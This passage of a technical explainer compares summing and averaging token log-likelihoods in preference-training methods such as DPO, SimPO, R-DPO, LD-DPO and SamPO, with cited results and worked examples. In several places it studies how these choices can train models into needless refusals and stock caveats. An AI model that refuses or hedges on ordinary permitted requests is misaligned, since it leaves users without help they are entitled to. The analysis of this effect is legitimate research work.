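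The design was meant to save memory and computing time and to avoid relying on DPO's log-ratio, which can disagree with the likelihoods that govern what the model writes. In nearly half of the UltraFeedback training pairs that a DPO-trained model ranked correctly by log-ratio, the rejected reply had the higher mean log-likelihood.

Without a reference model, differences in fluency affect training from the first step. In the earlier invented example, the answer with a stock caveat had a mean of −0.47 and the direct answer −0.80. With *β* = 2 and *γ* = 1, the factor corresponding to *d* is 0.84 if the hedged answer is rejected and 0.58 if it is chosen. SimPO pushes harder on the pairs that its starting scores get wrong, so the hedged answer's higher starting score does not mean that SimPO trains the model to add caveats. If the labels reject predictable caveats, their initial advantage makes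 SimPO correct them more strongly.

The same reasoning explains why the model usually wrote longer replies, often with repetitive passages, when Meng and colleagues removed the division by length from SimPO, even though summed log-likelihood favours short texts. Suppose the chosen reply is 34 tokens longer than the rejected one and tokens in both average a log-likelihood of −0.80. The chosen reply's sum then starts 27 lower. With *β* = 0.1 and no margin, the pair's *d* is 0.94, compared with 0.06 for a pair in which the chosen reply is 34 tokens shorter. Training therefore concentrates on pairs with longer chosen replies, and Meng and colleagues argue that it inflates the probability of long text to make up the deficit.

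For Mistral-Base, one of the four starting points, removing the division by length raised the average reply from 1,868 to 2,345 characters on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions, and from 699 to 851 tokens on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder ones. For Mistral-Instruct, the average rose from 539 to 679 tokens on Arena-Hard but fell from 2,193 to 2,067 characters on AlpacaEval 2. Quality fell for both models. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares each reply with one of its own, the length-controlled win rate dropped from 21.5 to 11.9 per cent for Mistral-Base and from 32.1 to 19.1 per cent for Mistral-Instruct. This measure uses a regression to estimate how often the model would have won if both replies had been equally long.

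Meng and colleagues also measured how strongly mean log-likelihood rose with reply length on held-out data. The rank correlation was 0.82 after training with the raw sum, 0.59 after DPO and 0.34 after SimPO. DPO falls in between because subtracting the reference model's log-likelihood removes the disadvantage that long replies start with. These correlations describe how a model scores existing text and are poor predictors of how long its own replies will be. In this experiment, the DPO models' replies were about as long as the SimPO models' or shorter.

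### Averaging with a reference model

Length-normalized DPO keeps the reference model and divides each reply's log-ratio by the reply's length. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) give a statistical reason for this in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*. The reference model removes the average effect of length, but the log-ratio still varies more for longer replies. If the log-ratios of individual tokens varied independently, the standard deviation for a 400-token reply would be twice that for a 100-token reply when the log-ratios are summed, and half when they are averaged.

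Length-normalized DPO resembles SimPO with a separate margin for each pair. In SimPO, the target margin between the chosen and rejected replies is the same for every pair. In length-normalized DPO, the chosen reply must improve on its lead or deficit under the reference model, which again cancels the advantage of predictable caveats.

The standard derivation of DPO does not justify averaging. DPO comes from an objective that maximizes reward while penalizing the model for moving away from the reference model. For the model that does best on this objective, the reward of a reply equals *β* times its summed log-ratio, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The sum appears because it is the log-ratio of the whole reply. The same equation does not hold for the mean, so the support for length-normalized DPO comes from experiments.

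ORPO, which has no reference model, averages over tokens, though this is easy to miss. It takes the geometric average *p* of each reply's token probabilities, compares the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) of the two replies, and adds a term that raises the likelihood of the chosen one. Using odds widens the gap between the replies. For mean token log-probabilities of −0.47 and −0.80, the log-odds differ by 0.71, more than twice the 0.33 difference between the means.

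IPO keeps the reference model and penalizes the squared distance between the gap in log-ratios and a fixed target of 1/(2*τ*), where *τ* is a constant. Meng and colleagues write this loss with summed log-ratios, whereas Hugging Face's training software averages them for its IPO option. The two versions need very different settings. With *τ* = 0.1, the target is 5. For two 200-token replies, the summed gap can reach 5 if each token's log-probability rises by 0.0125 in the chosen reply and falls by 0.0125 in the rejected one. For the averaged gap to reach 5 in the same way, each chosen token would have to become about 12 times as probable, which is impossible for any token whose probability is already above one twelfth.

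| Method | How it combines tokens | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Sum | Yes |
| Length-normalized DPO | Mean | Yes |
| SimPO | Mean, with a fixed margin | No |
| ORPO | Mean, converted to odds | No |
| IPO | Sum in Meng and colleagues' formula, mean in Hugging Face's software | Yes |

### Whether averaging shortens replies

The clearest evidence that averaging shortens replies comes from Ahrabian and colleagues. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on preference pairs about safety and tested it on prompts from a different collection about safety and helpfulness. For each method they searched over learning rates, training times and values of *β*. The best DPO model's replies averaged 119.8 tokens. The best length-normalized DPO model's replies were 15.9 per cent shorter, at about 101 tokens, and the best SimPO model's were 22.9 per cent shorter, at about 92. The three models had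 close quality scores from a reward model, which is trained on preference pairs to give each reply a single score. Length-normalized DPO scored 0.3 per cent above DPO, and SimPO 2.7 per cent above.

The difference in length shrank when Ahrabian and colleagues included less successful settings. Among the best quarter of runs, length-normalized DPO produced more very long replies than DPO. The search may also have affected the result, because it covered *β* from 0.01 to 0.5 for DPO and from 1.0 to 3.5 for length-normalized DPO. If the training replies were about as long as the outputs, the second range is equivalent, by the rescaling rule, to roughly 0.008 to 0.03 under the sum, which overlaps only the bottom of the first. The comparison therefore varies the strength of restraint as well as the way tokens are combined.

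All replies stopped at 256 tokens, so the experiment could not detect differences beyond that point. It also did not measure refusals, so a lower average length on safety prompts could come from fewer caveats or from more one-line refusals, which would mean very different things for users.

Meng and colleagues did not find the same pattern on general prompts. They trained each of four models with DPO and with SimPO and measured the replies on AlpacaEval 2.

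| Starting model | Length-controlled win rate, DPO | Length-controlled win rate, SimPO | Characters, DPO | Characters, SimPO | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 15.1% | 21.5% | 1,477 | 1,868 | +26% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8% | 32.1% | 1,808 | 2,193 | +21% |
| Llama-3-Base | 18.2% | 22.0% | 1,585 | 1,795 | +13% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3% | 44.7% | 1,883 | 1,825 | −3% |

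SimPO had a higher win rate than DPO in every row, but its replies were longer in three of the four. The lengths were nearly equal only on Llama-3-Instruct. (Elsewhere the paper gives DPO's length on that model as 1,837 characters, which would make the difference less than 1 per cent.) When Meng and colleagues relabelled the Llama-3-Instruct training pairs with a stronger reward model, DPO's replies grew to 2,000 characters and SimPO's shrank to 1,777, a difference of 11 per cent. The starting model and the prompts were the same, so the labels and the settings that went with them mattered at least as much as the method.

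Measured response lengths can conflict even for the same pair of trained models. Huang and colleagues reran Meng and colleagues' published models on Arena-Hard. For Llama-3-Instruct, they found 533 tokens for DPO and 505 for SimPO, close to the original 528 and 504. For Llama-3-Base, the order reversed. Meng and colleagues had reported 563 tokens for DPO and 704 for SimPO, while Huang and colleagues counted 921 and 796. The starting model, which had no preference training, went from 437 tokens to 1,254. A difference in how the two teams generated text must account for these changes, and it affected the lengths more than the choice of loss did.

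*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins* compares the sum and the mean more closely, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and pairs for which annotators had also said how strongly they preferred one reply. One version of DPO used summed log-ratios and required a larger gap for stronger preferences. A reward model scored its replies above those of ordinary DPO on 58.1 per cent of one set of 400 prompts and 54.8 per cent of another set of 800. With averaged log-ratios, the figures were 62.0 and 56.6 per cent. This is weak evidence for averaging, because both averaged results fall inside the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the summed version and each version had a single training run. The paper's best model reached 68.0 and 65.3 per cent with replies 2 to 4 per cent shorter than DPO's, but it also learned a separate scale for each prompt.

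Some developers of widely used open models use averaging. The Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 with length-normalized DPO, and for Olmo 3 it also filtered the preference data. These runs show that the method works at large scale, but the data and the rest of the training changed too, so we cannot tell from the finished models how much averaging contributed.

### When averaging hurts

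In a follow-up experiment, Meng and colleagues changed the DPO formula only by adding length normalization. On Mistral-Base the length-controlled win rate rose from 15.1 to 21.0 per cent, almost level with SimPO. On Mistral-Instruct it fell from 26.8 to 21.7 per cent. They attribute the difference to the training data. The pairs for Mistral-Base had a strong length bias, whereas the chosen and rejected replies for Mistral-Instruct had similar lengths.

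A study from May 2026 fits this explanation. Huang and colleagues developed a version of DPO that gives some tokens more weight than others. They prompt the model to judge which of the two replies is better and base the weights on how much attention each token receives when the model gives its verdict. The weights in each reply add up to its token count, so the method still behaves like a sum. In one test they removed the token-count factor, which turned the sum into a weighted mean.

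| Llama-3-Instruct | Weighted sum | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled win rate | 60.8% | 62.0% |
| AlpacaEval, raw win rate | 58.3% | 55.7% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.19 | 6.79 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 52.1% | 44.6% |

The drop on Arena-Hard is far larger than the variation Huang and colleagues found when they repeated the evaluation of the weighted-sum model, which was less than one point either way. A failure to rescale *β* does not explain the drop, because they raised *β* from 0.005 to 2.0, a factor of 400. The replies in their training pairs averaged 357 tokens (chosen) and 366 (rejected), so the rule would have given about 1.8.

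However, a *β* of roughly the right size may not be the best one. Huang and colleagues tried four values for the weighted sum but report only one for the weighted mean, so part of the gap could come from better tuning of the sum. They suggest that averaging harms the model because it departs from the objective behind DPO, which concerns the reward of the whole reply. That does not seem to be the full explanation, because averaging helped Mistral-Base.

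A simpler explanation is that the chosen replies in Huang and colleagues' pairs were slightly shorter than the rejected ones, so there was no bias towards length for averaging to remove. Averaging still made each token of a 50-token reply count eight times as much as a token of a 400-token reply. Where lengths are balanced, it may introduce this uneven weighting without correcting any bias. Two experiments on unbiased data are not enough to settle this, but they suggest comparing the lengths of chosen and rejected replies before deciding whether to sum or average.

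### Normalizing a penalty

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses averaging to deal with a different problem. DPO and SimPO look only at the difference between two replies, so the loss can fall even when both become less probable. The lost probability then goes to replies that are absent from the data and may be worse than either. The paper's remedy is a penalty that keeps the combined probability of the two replies near its starting value:

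$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar p(y_w)+\bar p(y_l)}{\bar p_{\text{ref}}(y_w)+\bar p_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)^2.$$

Here $\bar p$ is the geometric average of a reply's token probabilities and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

Whole-reply probabilities would not work well in this formula. In the earlier invented example, the refusal has a probability of about 0.03 and the direct answer about 10<sup>−14</sup>. Their total would depend almost entirely on the refusal, and the penalty would barely change if the answer became a thousand times less probable. The geometric averages are 0.61 and 0.45, so both replies contribute substantially to the total.

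In the same paper, a few tokens caused much of the drop in likelihood. After DPO training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most tokens had log-ratios between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in a reply was typically around −10. Such a token lowers the summed log-ratio by 10 whatever the reply's length, but it lowers the mean by 1.43 in a seven-token refusal and by 0.10 in a 100-token answer.

On that model, *Normalized Rewards* reports relative gains of more than 20 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 and more than 9 per cent on general tests. Its version of DPO adds both the penalty and length normalization, so its advantage over ordinary DPO does not isolate the effect of averaging. SimPO already averages, so the paper's version of it adds only the penalty.

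### REFA's objection

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) argue in *REFA* that length normalization replaces one shortcut with another. They reason that longer replies tend to have a higher mean log-likelihood, and that training reduces the loss by lowering the mean log-likelihood of rejected replies. They conclude that a model can reduce the loss by cutting rejected replies short, without learning what is wrong with them.

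The first step is a conjecture about some coherent replies, supported by a plot of UltraFeedback replies scored by two models. The trend appears in many datasets, as the work on uncertainty scores also found, but not in all. It is also a trend across different replies, so it doesn't show what happens when one reply is shortened. By the break-even rule, cutting a stock caveat from a reply would usually lower its mean, but cutting a difficult final step of a calculation would raise it.

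The second step is correct in saying that lowering the score of a rejected reply reduces the loss. The problem is that the third step takes the derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected reply's length, as if training could adjust that length. In offline training, the rejected reply is fixed text in a dataset. Training can change the probabilities of its tokens but cannot remove any of them, so it cannot reduce the loss by shortening the reply.

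Offline training can still affect when the model stops, through the end-of-sequence token. If a rejected reply's score includes this token, the loss lowers the probability of stopping at that point, which would make the model more likely to continue. Averaging strengthens this effect for short rejected replies, because each of their tokens has a larger weight. For short chosen replies, it strengthens the opposite effect, which makes the model more likely to stop. Neither effect matches the one Gupta and colleagues describe.

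In some versions of their method, the model generates new replies for training, and these could become shorter over several rounds. But each update still treats the sampled replies as fixed text, so it doesn't use a derivative with respect to length either.

REFA adds a penalty for stopping early:

$$\sum_y \lambda\, p(\text{end at } |y|)\,\max(0,\; T - |y|),$$

where |*y*| is the length of a reply and *T* is the length of the longest reply to the same prompt. Suppose a reply has 50 tokens, the longest has 250 and the model gives the end token a probability of 0.9. With *λ* = 0.00005, the penalty is 0.009. It applies to chosen and rejected replies alike, so it discourages a good short answer or a justified one-line refusal as much as a careless one.

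Larger values of *λ* did make replies longer, and the win rate peaked at a moderate value of about 0.00005. Gupta and colleagues also tested other penalties. One, which rewards the model for stopping where the training replies stop, shortened its outputs. Another sets a token budget, and the average length moved towards that budget as the penalty grew stronger. These experiments show that the end token is an effective way to control length, but they do not confirm the alleged shortcut, since a penalty on stopping would lengthen replies whether or not averaging had shortened them.

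In offline training, REFA's main version reached a length-controlled win rate of 22.8 per cent on Mistral-Base and 25.6 per cent on Llama-3-Base, against 21.5 and 22.0 for SimPO. The penalty may not explain all of the gain, because REFA also compares whole sets of good and bad replies instead of pairs. With fresh replies from Llama-3-Instruct, REFA's reported win rate is 49.7 per cent, against 44.7 for SimPO. This comparison is uneven because the SimPO figure comes from an earlier run by Meng and colleagues with a weaker reward model. Their later SimPO run, with better labels, reached 53.7 per cent.

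REFA's best result came after three rounds of generating replies and training on them.

| Round | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.4% | 38.7% |
| 2 | 47.9% | 50.8% |
| 3 | 52.2% | 60.3% |

The difference between the raw and length-controlled win rates grew from 1.3 points to 8.1. The model improved on both measures, but by the third round a good part of its raw win rate seems to have come from longer replies.

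### The same choice in online reinforcement learning

In online reinforcement learning, a model writes new replies throughout training, and a reward model or an automatic check scores them. Developers again have to decide whether to divide by length. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, samples a group of replies to each prompt. It calculates each reply's advantage *A* by subtracting the group's average reward from the reply's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, so *A* is positive if the reply did better than average. The original version then averages over the *n* tokens of each reply, so each token has the weight *A/n* at the start of an update.

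Dividing by length favours short replies when they are good and long replies when they are bad. With an advantage of 1, each token of a 100-token reply receives a push of 0.01, compared with 0.001 for a 1,000-token reply, so training reinforces short successes more strongly per token. With an advantage of −1, each token of the longer reply receives only a tenth of the penalty, so training discourages long failures less. Liu and colleagues made this criticism in 2025 and proposed Dr. GRPO, which removes the division by length and by the standard deviation. In their mathematics experiments, wrong answers became shorter with no loss of accuracy.

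This argument has a firmer basis than REFA's because it relies on the weights given to replies that the model wrote, rather than treating length as something training can adjust directly. The model keeps sampling, so a weaker penalty on long failures can change what it writes next. A model with no good answer could therefore learn to ramble, adding doubts and second attempts, though experiments on mathematics do not show whether it would also add caveats in conversation.

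GSPO, which Alibaba's Qwen team introduced in 2025, averages over tokens when it computes the ratio used to limit updates. GSPO and related methods compare the probability of a reply under the current model with its probability under the slightly older model that wrote it, and they limit the update if the ratio is too far from 1. GRPO computes a ratio for each token. GSPO computes one for the whole reply and takes its *n*-th root, where *n* is the number of tokens, which gives the exponential of the mean log-ratio. If each token of a 1,000-token reply has a log-ratio of 0.01, the ratio is about 22,000 without the root and 1.01 with it. Without the root, a single limit could not suit both short and long replies.

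Taking the *n*th root keeps GSPO's ratios comparable across lengths but does not fix the weighting problem. Differentiating the ratio produces a factor of 1/*n*, so each token's weight is again close to *A/n*. The criticism of how GRPO treats long failures therefore also applies to GSPO.

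## Other ways to control length in preference training

Averaging changes the weight of every token, even when the preference data has no length bias to correct. Developers who want shorter replies can instead filter the preference pairs, add a length term to the loss, or count only some of the tokens. These methods all work with either DPO's usual summed log-ratios or averaged ones.

### Filtering the preference pairs

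The Allen Institute for AI used both filtering and averaging for Olmo 3 Instruct, the everyday chat version of its open model. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes two main sources of preference pairs. In the first, a model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen reply and a model with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected one. In the second, a GPT model rated replies from several models, and the developers used the worst as the rejected reply. Chosen replies tended to be longer in both sources, because larger models write more and judges tend to prefer longer replies. The chosen reply was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the pairs from the first source, and at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the GPT-rated pairs.

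The developers limited this difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn pairs. They chose the limit by training models on data with several cutoffs, comparing the models' scores with their reply lengths, and trying the models out. They did not limit the difference in other pairs, including those about mathematics, because longer replies help with reasoning.

The filter made the model's replies much shorter but lowered its scores on mathematics tests such as MATH and AIME. Since the filter was not applied to the mathematics pairs, the brevity the model learned from chat must have carried over. In informal trials, the staff almost always preferred the model with shorter replies, and they kept it despite the lower scores. After reinforcement learning, however, the length-controlled model became the better one. The report conjectures that this happened because the 7-billion-parameter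 model had to fit each reply into a fixed window of about 8,000 tokens during that stage, and a concise model could use the space better.

| Test | 7B, before DPO | 7B, after DPO | 7B, final | 32B, before DPO | 32B, after DPO | 32B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
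| Safety | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

These scores are for the released models, so they show the gains from each stage of training but not the separate effect of the filter. The lower mathematics scores suggest that the filter removed some useful working, while the staff's preference suggests that it also removed padding. The staff's impressions and the single safety score don't show whether refusals or hedges became more common.

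A length filter can also change what a model learns about refusing. It would keep a pair with a 7-token refusal and a 40-token answer, but drop the same refusal paired with a 200-token answer. If the answer was the chosen reply, the model loses an example of a request it should not refuse. Olmo 3 lists safety prompts, which make up about a tenth of the preference data, separately from chat, so the filter probably spared most deliberate refusals. It could still have removed pairs with needless refusals from ordinary chat.

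*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a method called LIFT, which keeps the existing pairs but adds explicit length instructions to their prompts. The model then learns to follow a requested length instead of a general preference for short or long replies.

### Penalizing length in the loss

Filtering the data may not be enough, because DPO can exaggerate a small length bias. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on two sets of human preferences, one for conversations and one for summaries. Chosen replies were only 5 per cent longer than rejected ones in the conversations and 8 per cent longer in the summaries, but the DPO models wrote replies about twice as long as those in the data. A DPO model's log-ratios had little or no correlation with length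 on replies from the datasets, but length explained 30 to 46 per cent of their variation on the model's own replies. The bias therefore appeared mainly in text unlike the training data, so filtering that data cannot remove it directly.

Their remedy, R-DPO, subtracts a constant *α* for every token from the reward that training is meant to maximize. Following the standard derivation of DPO with this change gives the loss

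$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(R_w - R_l) + \alpha\,(n_w - n_l)\big).$$

The penalty has a plus sign because the added term accounts for part of the label. If people chose the longer reply, the formula attributes some of that choice to length, which leaves less for the model to learn. The model has more to learn if they chose the shorter reply despite its length.

Suppose a pair consists of a 50-token refusal with reasons and a 300-token hedged answer. With *α* = 0.005, R-DPO's length term has a magnitude of 1.25. At the first step, the factor *d*, which sets how strongly the pair affects training, is 0.22 if the answer is labelled as preferred and 0.78 if the refusal is. In ordinary DPO, *d* starts at 0.50 in both cases. R-DPO still gives every token in the pair the same weight *βd*, whether it is padding or useful detail. Like the summed likelihood, it is also sensitive to uniform changes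 in log-probability.

Park and colleagues found that the penalty kept replies much closer to their original length. With GPT-4 as the judge, win rates rose slightly for conversations and fell slightly for summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. The benefit was clearer between models that wrote equally long replies. Raising *β* also shortens DPO's replies, and R-DPO models with a low *β* matched the length of DPO models with a high *β*. At that matched length, R-DPO's win rates were close to 20 per cent better on conversations and 15 per cent better on summaries.

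In one run on the conversations, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of replies within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and its win rate peaked there. With the penalty, the win rate rose throughout two passes and ended higher, with replies about half as long. This suggests that much of the extra text was padding, because removing it did not reduce quality as measured by the judge. The results for summaries are less clear, and the small drop there might reflect lost detail. The conversations came from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, which would have been well suited to counting refusals, but Park and colleagues measured only length, win rates and distance from the reference model.

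### Discounting the end of the longer reply

LD-DPO reduces the weight of only the tokens by which one reply exceeds the other. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, replace the log-likelihood of a reply with

$$\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \alpha \sum_{t=m+1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where *m* is the length of the shorter reply and *α* lies between 0 and 1. (This *α* is unrelated to the one in R-DPO.) The shorter reply keeps its ordinary log-likelihood, because it has no tokens beyond *m*. With *α* = 1 the method is ordinary DPO, and with *α* = 0 everything after token *m* drops out of the score. In the pair above, *α* = 0.5 gives the first 50 tokens of the answer full weight and the other 250 half weight, so the answer has the influence of 175 tokens instead of 300.

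Liu and colleagues justify LD-DPO with a proof that DPO is sensitive to length, but the result depends on using raw probabilities rather than log-likelihoods. They differentiate the loss with respect to each reply's probability and find that the derivative is larger for the less probable reply, which is usually the longer one. This happens because the loss depends on the logarithm of the probability, which changes a lot when a tiny probability changes slightly. With respect to log-likelihoods, the two derivatives are the same size, *βd*. A simpler argument for LD-DPO is that its discount reduces the extra influence that a sum gives to the longer reply.

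LD-DPO had the highest length-controlled win rate on all six models trained on UltraFeedback, and its AlpacaEval 2 replies were 8 to 39 per cent shorter than DPO's. The table gives the results for two of the models.

| Method | Llama-3-Instruct, tokens | Llama-3-Instruct, length-controlled win rate | Llama-3-Base, tokens | Llama-3-Base, length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 326 | 38.3% | 167 | 8.4% |
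| DPO | 393 | 40.2% | 235 | 12.6% |
| R-DPO | 318 | 41.1% | 155 | 12.2% |
| LD-DPO | 308 | 44.0% | 144 | 16.8% |

The comparison somewhat favours LD-DPO, because Liu and colleagues tried ten values of its *α* but only one for R-DPO. When they discounted only the chosen replies on Llama-3-Instruct, they got 352 tokens, and discounting only the rejected ones gave 351, so both discounts were needed to reach the full method's 308.

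On Llama-3-Instruct, lowering *α* from 1 to 0.5 shortened replies considerably and improved their scores, so most of the text removed was probably padding. Lowering it further shortened replies only a little and reduced their scores, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the loss of content that people value. The best setting ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 among the three instruction-trained models, so a developer would have to search for it.

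They did not count refusals or hedges, but the formula suggests how it would affect them. If one answer in the pair is a seven-token refusal, only the first seven tokens of the other answer would count in full. Whether a model will refuse is usually clear from its opening words, which keep their full weight. An opening hedge such as "I'm not a doctor, but" also keeps its weight. A caveat at the end of a long answer loses weight, as does the last step of a calculation or a closing warning that the user needs.

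### Sampling equal numbers of tokens

*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces SamPO, which removes the difference in token counts by sampling. SamPO computes a log-ratio for every token in both replies. It keeps all *m* tokens of the shorter reply and draws *m* at random from the longer one. It then sums the selected tokens' log-ratios for each reply and puts the two sums into the ordinary DPO loss.

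SamPO counts all 50 tokens of the refusal and 50 of the answer's 300. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of each token in the chosen reply by 0.04 and lowered that of each token in the rejected reply by 0.04. If the answer is the chosen reply, DPO's summed gap is 12 − (−2) = 14, and SamPO's is 2 − (−2) = 4. The table uses *β* = 0.1 and, for R-DPO, *α* = 0.005. The total weight of a reply is *βd* times the number of its tokens the method counts.

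| Method | *d* if the answer is chosen | *d* if the refusal is chosen | Total weight of the answer, if chosen | Total weight of the refusal, if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.20 | 0.20 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| R-DPO | 0.07 | 0.46 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| SamPO | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

R-DPO trains seven times as hard on this pair when the label favours the refusal as when it favours the answer. A length penalty can therefore slow a model in learning not to refuse when the preferred answers are long. SamPO treats the two labels alike and gives both replies the same total weight. Like averaging, it also cancels any uniform rise or fall in log-probability.

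On average over many draws, SamPO's gap equals *m*, the length of the shorter reply, times the difference between the two mean log-ratios. SamPO therefore behaves like the averaged loss with *β* multiplied by *m*, plus random noise. In this pair, SamPO's *β* of 0.1 corresponds to 5.0 under a plain average. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also uses a *β* of 5.0 to train an OLMo 2 model with averaged log-ratios.

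The noise arises because each draw leaves 250 of the answer's 300 log-ratios out of the loss, although the model still processes the whole text. A token that gives a wrong dose has a one-in-six chance of entering the loss in each draw. Over three passes with a fresh draw each time, it has a 58 per cent chance of never entering it. Averaging would include the token every time, at a sixth of the weight of a token in the refusal. Neither method distinguishes tokens in useful details from tokens in stock disclaimers.

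Lu and colleagues compared the two approaches on the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model. Their averaged version multiplies the difference in means by the average length of the two replies.

| Tulu 2 13B | Tokens | Length-controlled win rate | Average of five other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 262 | 10.0% | 49.7 |
| DPO | 372 | 15.0% | 52.8 |
| R-DPO | 250 | 13.4% | 52.6 |
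| Averaged log-ratios | 283 | 14.5% | 52.4 |
| SamPO | 339 | 17.6% | 53.0 |

SamPO had the best scores but shortened DPO's replies by only 9 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for averaging. The two methods also differ in scale. For the 50-token and 300-token pair, the averaged version multiplies the difference in means by 175 and SamPO multiplies it by 50, so the averaged version in effect uses a *β* three and a half times as large. A smaller scale might have helped the averaged version too, so the experiment is weak evidence that sampling itself is better.

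The SamPO paper's best evidence that unequal lengths do harm comes from 27,000 UltraFeedback pairs in which the chosen reply was always shorter. Ordinary DPO on these pairs cut Tulu 2's average on the five tests from 49.7 to 40.6, and its score on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions, from 37.2 to 6.0. With SamPO, the average stayed at 49.7 and the IFEval score fell only to 33.9, so sampling prevented most of the damage but did not improve the model.

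With a smaller model, SamPO produced shorter replies than DPO in conversations (an average of 113 tokens, compared with 250) but longer summaries (70 tokens, compared with 54). Its win rate was higher than DPO's on both.

In some sample outputs, the SamPO model leaves out padding that the DPO model includes. When asked about two sisters' budgets, the DPO model added an unnecessary variable and several irrelevant conditions, and the SamPO model did not. In another example, the DPO model wrongly denied that a Japanese battleship had been named *Yamato* and then described the ship. Lu and colleagues call the SamPO model's reply correct, but it dates the launch to 1941 and the commissioning to 1942, each a year late, so a reply with less padding was not necessarily more accurate. Like Liu and colleagues, Lu and colleagues did not count refusals or hedges.

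### Later tests of the 2024 methods

More recent comparisons are less favourable to these methods. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) makes the preference signals less dependent on length and leaves the DPO loss unchanged. It reports a higher win rate and better length control than R-DPO.

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) reran R-DPO and SamPO on judgments from 227 human annotators. The annotators chose the longer reply 73 per cent of the time when it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. The table includes a measure of how much each trained model relied on length. It is the difference, in percentage points, between how well the model's log-ratios predicted the annotators' choices when one reply was much longer and when the lengths were similar.

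| Method | Qwen2.5 0.5B, tokens | Qwen2.5 0.5B, reliance on length | Llama 3.1 8B, tokens | Llama 3.1 8B, reliance on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 288.6 | – | 309.7 | – |
| DPO | 384.5 | 12.6 | 378.2 | 9.5 |
| R-DPO | 310.8 | −4.0 | 317.4 | −3.8 |
| SamPO | 420.9 | 8.8 | 382.8 | 6.1 |
| BA-DPO | 341.3 | 1.9 | 343.9 | 3.4 |

R-DPO removed 77 per cent of the length that DPO had added to the smaller model's replies and 89 per cent of the length it had added to the larger model's. Ferrara and colleagues argue that R-DPO went too far, because the negative figures mean that the models had begun to favour shorter replies. SamPO relied less on length than DPO but did not shorten replies, possibly because equalizing the token counts also shrinks the gap in the loss, so the model learns from each pair for longer. In the worked example, *d* was still 0.40 under SamPO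 when it had fallen to 0.20 under DPO. Consistent with this, the SamPO models moved further from the reference model than the DPO models did.

R-DPO's effect depends heavily on the strength of its length penalty, *α*. These results use *α* = 0.005. In a test on the smaller model with *α* = 0.02, replies collapsed to 138 tokens. Annotators preferred much longer replies by odds of about 2.7 to 1. For a pair that differs by 200 tokens, *α* = 0.005 attributes the same odds to length, but *α* = 0.02 attributes odds of 55 to 1, so the loss treats almost every choice of a longer reply as bias. The collapsed replies also used Markdown more often than DPO's, which suggests that training had shifted from one superficial feature to another.

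Ferrara and colleagues developed BA-DPO, which learns the size of the length correction from the labels. It adds a constant to the gap when the chosen reply is much longer than the rejected one and subtracts it when the chosen reply is much shorter. This removed about half of the length that DPO had added. Ferrara and colleagues also prove that the labels alone cannot determine how much to remove. If annotators consistently prefer longer replies, the data look the same whether length makes replies better or the annotators share a bias towards it. By default, the method stays close to the reference model's behaviour, and a developer who wants something else has to set a target.

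The same correction works for any feature a program can detect in a reply, so a developer could apply it to refusals or to a count of hedges. Ferrara and colleagues tested it on length, formatting and the names in signatures, but not on refusals or hedges. In the test with names, annotators had two biases, one towards names associated with women and one towards names associated with Black people. When the researchers corrected only the first bias, they removed 28 per cent of it and left the second almost unchanged. When they corrected both, they removed 89 per cent of the first. Correcting only for length could similarly leave a bias towards refusals or hedges in place.

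## What happens to refusals in preference training

A refusal can be forty times shorter than the answer it is compared with, so the choice between summing and averaging likelihoods matters more for refusals than for most replies. In preference data, a short refusal is preferred to a long harmful answer when the request is harmful, but rejected in favour of a long helpful answer when the request only sounds alarming.

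### A 10-token refusal and a 400-token answer

Suppose the refusal has 10 tokens and the answer has 400. A developer who uses the sum with *β* = 0.1 switches to the mean and multiplies *β* by 200, a typical reply length, to get 20. The per-token weight is *βd* for the sum and *βd/n* for the mean, with *d* = 0.5 at the start of training.

| | Sum, *β* = 0.1 | Mean, *β* = 20 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
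| Each refusal token | 0.05 | 1.0 | 20 times |
| Each answer token | 0.05 | 0.025 | half |
| Whole refusal | 0.5 | 10 | 20 times |
| Whole answer | 20 | 10 | half |

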